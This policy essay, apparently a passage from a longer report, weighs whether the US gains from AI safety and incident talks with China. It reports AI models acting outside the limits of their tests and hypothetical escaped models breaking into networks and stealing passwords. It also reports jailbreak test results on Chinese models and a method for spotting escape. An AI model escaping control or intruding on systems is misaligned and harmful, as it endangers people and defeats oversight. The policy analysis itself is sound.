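They accept that many other safety methods would improve a rival's models at least a little. A Chinese army would find an obedient model more useful than an unreliable one. But a Chinese model that escaped its developer's control could harm Americans too.

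As an invented example, suppose that sharing one method would cut the chance of a disastrous accident in China over the next year from 2% to 1%, but would bring Chinese models forward by two weeks. Sharing makes sense only if avoiding the disaster is worth at least 200 weeks, or nearly four years, of American lead. A person who fears that such an accident could kill millions will probably accept that trade, but one who thinks losing the race would be just as disastrous will refuse. Sharing would give up less of the lead if the American laboratory planned to publish the method soon anyway.

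## What talks could give a country that is trying to win

A meeting with Chinese officials is a distraction from the race only if the United States gives up more than it gets. Critics have mostly examined what it gives up. Supporters tend to describe the gains as good for the world, which is unlikely to persuade someone whose first aim is to beat China. But at least four of them would also help a country that only wanted to win: knowledge of Chinese AI and its weak points, early warning of accidents, better safeguards on Chinese models that criminals could use against Americans, and influence over international rules.

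### Bessent's case for competing and talking

Scott Bessent has made the fullest official case for talking to China while competing with it. On 10 November 2026 he told the National Committee on US–China Relations, a New York group that promotes contact between the two countries, that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about how far the countries differ, The Straits Times reports. He said their interests and their approaches to problems would not always coincide, but he still wanted a dialogue to guard against risks that both countries face and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He presented it alongside new boards for trade and investment, in a relationship meant "to de-risk, not to decouple", as Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes him.

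Two governments that expect to go on competing each have a selfish reason to find out quickly whether a strange event was an accident, so this argument doesn't depend on trusting Beijing. But Bessent was speaking to a friendly audience nine days before a summit, and he was mostly describing what he expected from the talks. The chip rule his department had helped write came out six days after the speech, which at least suggests he meant what he said about competing.

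### Insight into Chinese AI

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, makes the most hawkish argument for talking. Her job was to keep sensitive technology away from the wrong Chinese buyers. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that she called dialogue a form of "self-preservation" because it shows Americans where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. She argued that a country that stays away can't understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

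Contact can produce this kind of insight for American export control officers in Beijing. They can visit a Chinese factory to check what it does with an American product only if China's Commerce Ministry arranges the visit. The ministry had long been delaying visits when Washington announced in October 2022 that it would restrict companies it couldn't check. Visits resumed, and by December about two dozen Chinese companies had passed. To get these visits, the Americans had needed both the threat of restrictions and someone in Beijing to make the arrangements.

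AI talks have not produced any site visits, but they could teach Americans things that testing a model can't. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and measure what it does. In a crisis, Washington would also need to know which official can order a company to withdraw the model, how fast news of an accident would reach Xi, and whether the Chinese armed forces would treat a break-in by an American model as an attack.

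Some of this is available without a meeting. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, point out from public sources that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control".

Chinese officials can also read Chu's remarks. They will prepare what they say, and are unlikely to volunteer a weakness to people who talk about exploiting it. But the Americans can still learn from who attends and which questions the Chinese side avoids. In one day in Geneva, the American delegation learned that Beijing had sent diplomats to a technical meeting and cared mostly about chips.

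A better example comes from autumn 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that Trump would start a military crisis before the American election. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) credits unofficial (Track II) contacts with telling the Pentagon about this fear. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then reassured his Chinese counterpart by phone. Milley later told the Senate that American intelligence had picked up the same fear, so the contacts may only have confirmed it. Confirmation is still useful, because a general is more likely to act on an intelligence report if people who know the Chinese leadership tell him the same thing.

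### Warning of accidents

In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts asked both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. The government that owned the network might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Models from both countries have already been involved in smaller accidents. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3, that acted outside the limits of their tests in 2026.

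An alert about a loose AI model could help Americans whichever country the model came from. If the model was Chinese, American companies would have more time to block it. If it was American, Chinese officials would be less likely to retaliate, though how much less depends on what the alert contains.

Suppose Chinese officials see a 20% chance that a break-in was deliberate, and Washington sends a message calling it an accident. If they believe Washington would send that message after 90% of real accidents and 50% of deliberate attacks, their suspicion falls only to about 12%. Now suppose the message also lists the addresses from which the model is operating and the passwords it has stolen, so that Chinese engineers can shut it out. Few deliberate attackers would give that away. If Chinese officials would expect such a message after only 5% of deliberate attacks, but still after 90% of accidents,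 their suspicion falls to about 1%. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that an alert should help the recipient stop the model.

Beijing may not send alerts about its own accidents, because governments are slow to report anything embarrassing. Moscow had had a hotline to Washington for more than 20 years when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. The Soviet Union still said nothing in public for more than two days, and spoke only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. A government also can't pass on what its companies haven't told it, and Elmgren and Koh describe domestic systems for reporting AI incidents as underdeveloped in both China and the United States.

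### Safeguards on Chinese models

In a 2025 CAISI test using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites a later test in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Criminals in the United States can download either model, so better safeguards on them would protect Americans directly.

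They would also protect China, which gives Beijing a self-interested reason to act. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said in November that the Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do, according to *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026). A successful attack on China would also hurt Americans. Tech Policy Press cites an estimate that a cyberattack that shut down large parts of Chinese manufacturing would affect the world about as much as the COVID pandemic.

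If specialists compared how they test models, Chinese companies might find and fix more problems before release. But anyone with modest skill can train an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests, so safeguards built into the model would mostly stop amateurs. A developer can do more by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or by not releasing the weights of a model that fails its tests.

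But Brookings wants open-source policy kept out of the talks. China would accept talks on those terms most easily, but they may be the least able to secure the most useful safeguard. Seventeen Chinese companies have already signed safety commitments, so some improvements will come without talks, and only what the talks add or speed up should count as their benefit.

### A say in the rules

Three Americans, including Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren, travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) argue in *Ahead of Beijing* that without such visits, American voices will be "absent when the frameworks are being built".

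The first such framework may be a form for reporting incidents. To run the incident channel, the two governments have to agree on what counts as an incident and what an alert should contain. Elmgren and Koh suggest starting from existing templates. One comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that does not include China, and another from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. Chinese officials who filled in a form based on these templates would be using Western definitions, and other countries might copy a form that both leading AI powers used.

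Anything larger seems unlikely for now. Trump rejects international control of AI, so American diplomats have few rules to promote, and Beijing would rather write rules at the United Nations, where it can find more support. There is less evidence for this benefit than for the other three.

### Rivals that made agreements and kept racing

Even these modest gains might disappear if Beijing acted in bad faith, as opponents of talks assume it will. But during the Cold War, two hostile governments kept several narrow agreements while they continued to race. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow opened a hotline. It carried text so that each side would have time to read a message carefully before answering. Freeman and McFarland write that the two governments used it dozens of times.

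One past use of the hotline was close to what an AI alert would do. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. The hotline did not slow the arms race. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to roughly 40,000 in 1986.

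In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published a few weeks after the Geneva meeting, Ruhl (2024) looked to Cold War arrangements like these for a way to handle AI accidents.

The US and Soviet navies kept competing after the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In the 1980s the US Navy was trying to expand to 600 ships while its annual meetings with Soviet officers continued. Neither navy wanted to lose ships and sailors in a collision, and captains could see for themselves whether the other side was following the rules. The US and China would also share an interest in avoiding accidents if they set up an AI incident channel, but compliance would be harder to check, because Washington might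 never learn of an accident that Beijing chose not to report. A War on the Rocks article about uncrewed ships and aircraft favours more agreements of this kind with China but acknowledges that successful ones have been rare.

### China's record with crisis lines

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. The table shows what happened, according to Freeman and McFarland, when Americans tried to reach China in six tense moments, sometimes through these links and sometimes by other means.

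| Year | Event | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Clinton calls President Jiang | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The ambassador calls the Foreign Ministry | No answer for 12 hours |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The Navy asks for it back by radio | The ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
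| 2020 | Chinese leaders fear an American attack | Milley calls his counterpart | The call goes through and reassures them |
| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary try to reach their counterparts | They get no one |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence secretary calls on the defence link | China refuses the call |

Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the presidential line went unanswered in 2001 too. This may be consistent with the 12-hour delay, which involved a call from the ambassador.

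Only one attempt in six led to a prompt and useful conversation. That is a poor record, although the list probably makes the lines look worse than they are, because a crisis that a call prevented attracts little attention. Freeman and McFarland conclude that Washington should not rely on these lines in a crisis, but they would keep negotiating them because doing so helps to repair relations afterwards.

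They give several reasons for the silence. Chinese leaders think a hotline encourages the United States to take risks near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage. Lower-ranking officials are also afraid to speak to a foreign government until the leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days.

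Some of this applies less to AI. The United States sends spy planes near China on purpose and Beijing wants the flights to stop, whereas nobody wants a malfunctioning model to break into a hospital's computers. Beijing could still complain that an incident channel makes it easier for American companies to take risks with powerful models. Chinese officials' fear of speaking without permission would be at least as great a problem, because an AI system could do its damage before their leaders had met.

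China's response may also depend on how it sees the event. In 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023 it felt wronged and did not want to talk. In 2020 it feared that an attack was coming and wanted information. If an American model had already damaged Chinese hospitals, Beijing might well refuse the call. It would have more reason to answer if it had found an intruder in a military network and did not know who had sent it.

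Even a hotline that prevented only one crisis in six could be worth keeping, because it would be cheap. If there were a 1% chance each year that an AI accident would lead to a military crisis, the hotline would prevent one crisis every 600 years on average. Staffing it for 600 years with five people, at $200,000 a year each, would cost $600 million, about a quarter of the price of one American destroyer. The calculation would change if American officials trusted the hotline so much that they neglected other precautions.

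The case for talks would also be weaker if Washington had to make concessions to get Beijing to take part. Elmgren and Koh warn that China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier arrangements. They think China is less likely to do so when both governments are about equally worried, and they see signs that both have become more worried since Anthropic announced Mythos.

### What China would learn

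American delegates also give away information. Chinese officials can learn which dangers worry the Americans most, which agencies are in charge and who the specialists are. On the April trip, one of the three Americans, a retired FBI agent, presented a method for spotting early signs that an AI system is escaping control. The method was adapted from the way intelligence agencies watch for an attack. In return, the visitors had private conversations with Chinese researchers and officials. The trade is reasonable if the method mainly helps people keep their models under control.

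If the two countries shared information equally about what their frontier models can do, China would gain more because it is behind. Chinese developers would learn what is possible and where to concentrate, while Americans would mostly hear about abilities that their own models had reached months earlier. Sharing this information could also lead developers to take more risks in a close race, as it does in Armstrong's model.

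The leading country would probably gain more than its rival from talks about how each government makes decisions. Americans argue about AI policy in hearings, lawsuits and newspapers, and the experts Beall met in Beijing already knew which members of Congress had sponsored which bills. Beijing publishes much less about who would decide what in an emergency. Someone who wants to win the race should therefore want the two sides to discuss procedures but not unreleased models.

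China may refuse to answer. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, says that in nuclear matters Beijing values its ability to retaliate and a high level of secrecy over reassuring its rivals. The Americans could agree on each question in advance and answer only those that the Chinese side also answered.

### A narrow dialogue

The September 2026 agreement is narrow and non-binding. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore compares it to confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

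The two governments still have to design the channel. Lucy Luo, now a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, has studied whether a US–China AI hotline is feasible, and Elmgren and Koh have published detailed recommendations. Elmgren and Koh would limit alerts to sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is needed. A model that was shutting down power stations would meet that standard, but the OpenAI model that got into an Australian health statistics service probably would not. Senator Cantwell's proposal of 7 October, described in IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026), covers any serious AI incident that threatens either country's security. This broader standard would leave more room for argument during an emergency.

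In Elmgren and Koh's design, the State Department would run the American end with technical help from CAISI, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because Beijing tends to cut military contacts first when it is angry. The existing defence link also requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which would make it useless against a fast-moving model.

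Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They say such arrangements survive when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. China nevertheless cancelled the maritime meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and they did not resume until 2024, so a good design does not guarantee that China will attend.

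Narrow aims have worked at least once. After Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to discuss AI, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that the talks could become a "ritual airing of grievances". It advised the governments to leave out export controls and Chinese surveillance and to look for an early success, such as an understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons. The meeting that followed in Geneva consisted largely of grievances, but Biden and Xi reached almost exactly that understanding in November 2024.

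A dialogue with the following features would keep most of the likely benefits at a low cost:

- It covers accidents, methods of testing and misuse by criminals, and leaves out chips, access to models and limits on development.
- Alerts are written and technical, and a duty officer can acknowledge one without replying for the government. Freeman and McFarland recommend this for crisis lines in general, following a proposal by Ruhl.
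- Civilian specialists run the channel and send routine test messages, so that each side knows it works.
- The specialists meet three or four times a year on fixed dates, whether or not the presidents have a summit coming up.
- Neither government pays the other to take part, and either can leave.

Such a dialogue would have little influence over what Chinese companies release, and it would rely on Beijing to report its own accidents. But it would let Washington explain an American accident and give American officials regular contact with the people who would handle a Chinese one.

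Several sceptics already accept much of this. McGuire would also leave chips out of the talks, R Street welcomes crisis channels, and Sacks is interested in common cyber standards. Senator Blumenthal might need more persuading, because none of these features would stop a Chinese delegate from spying.
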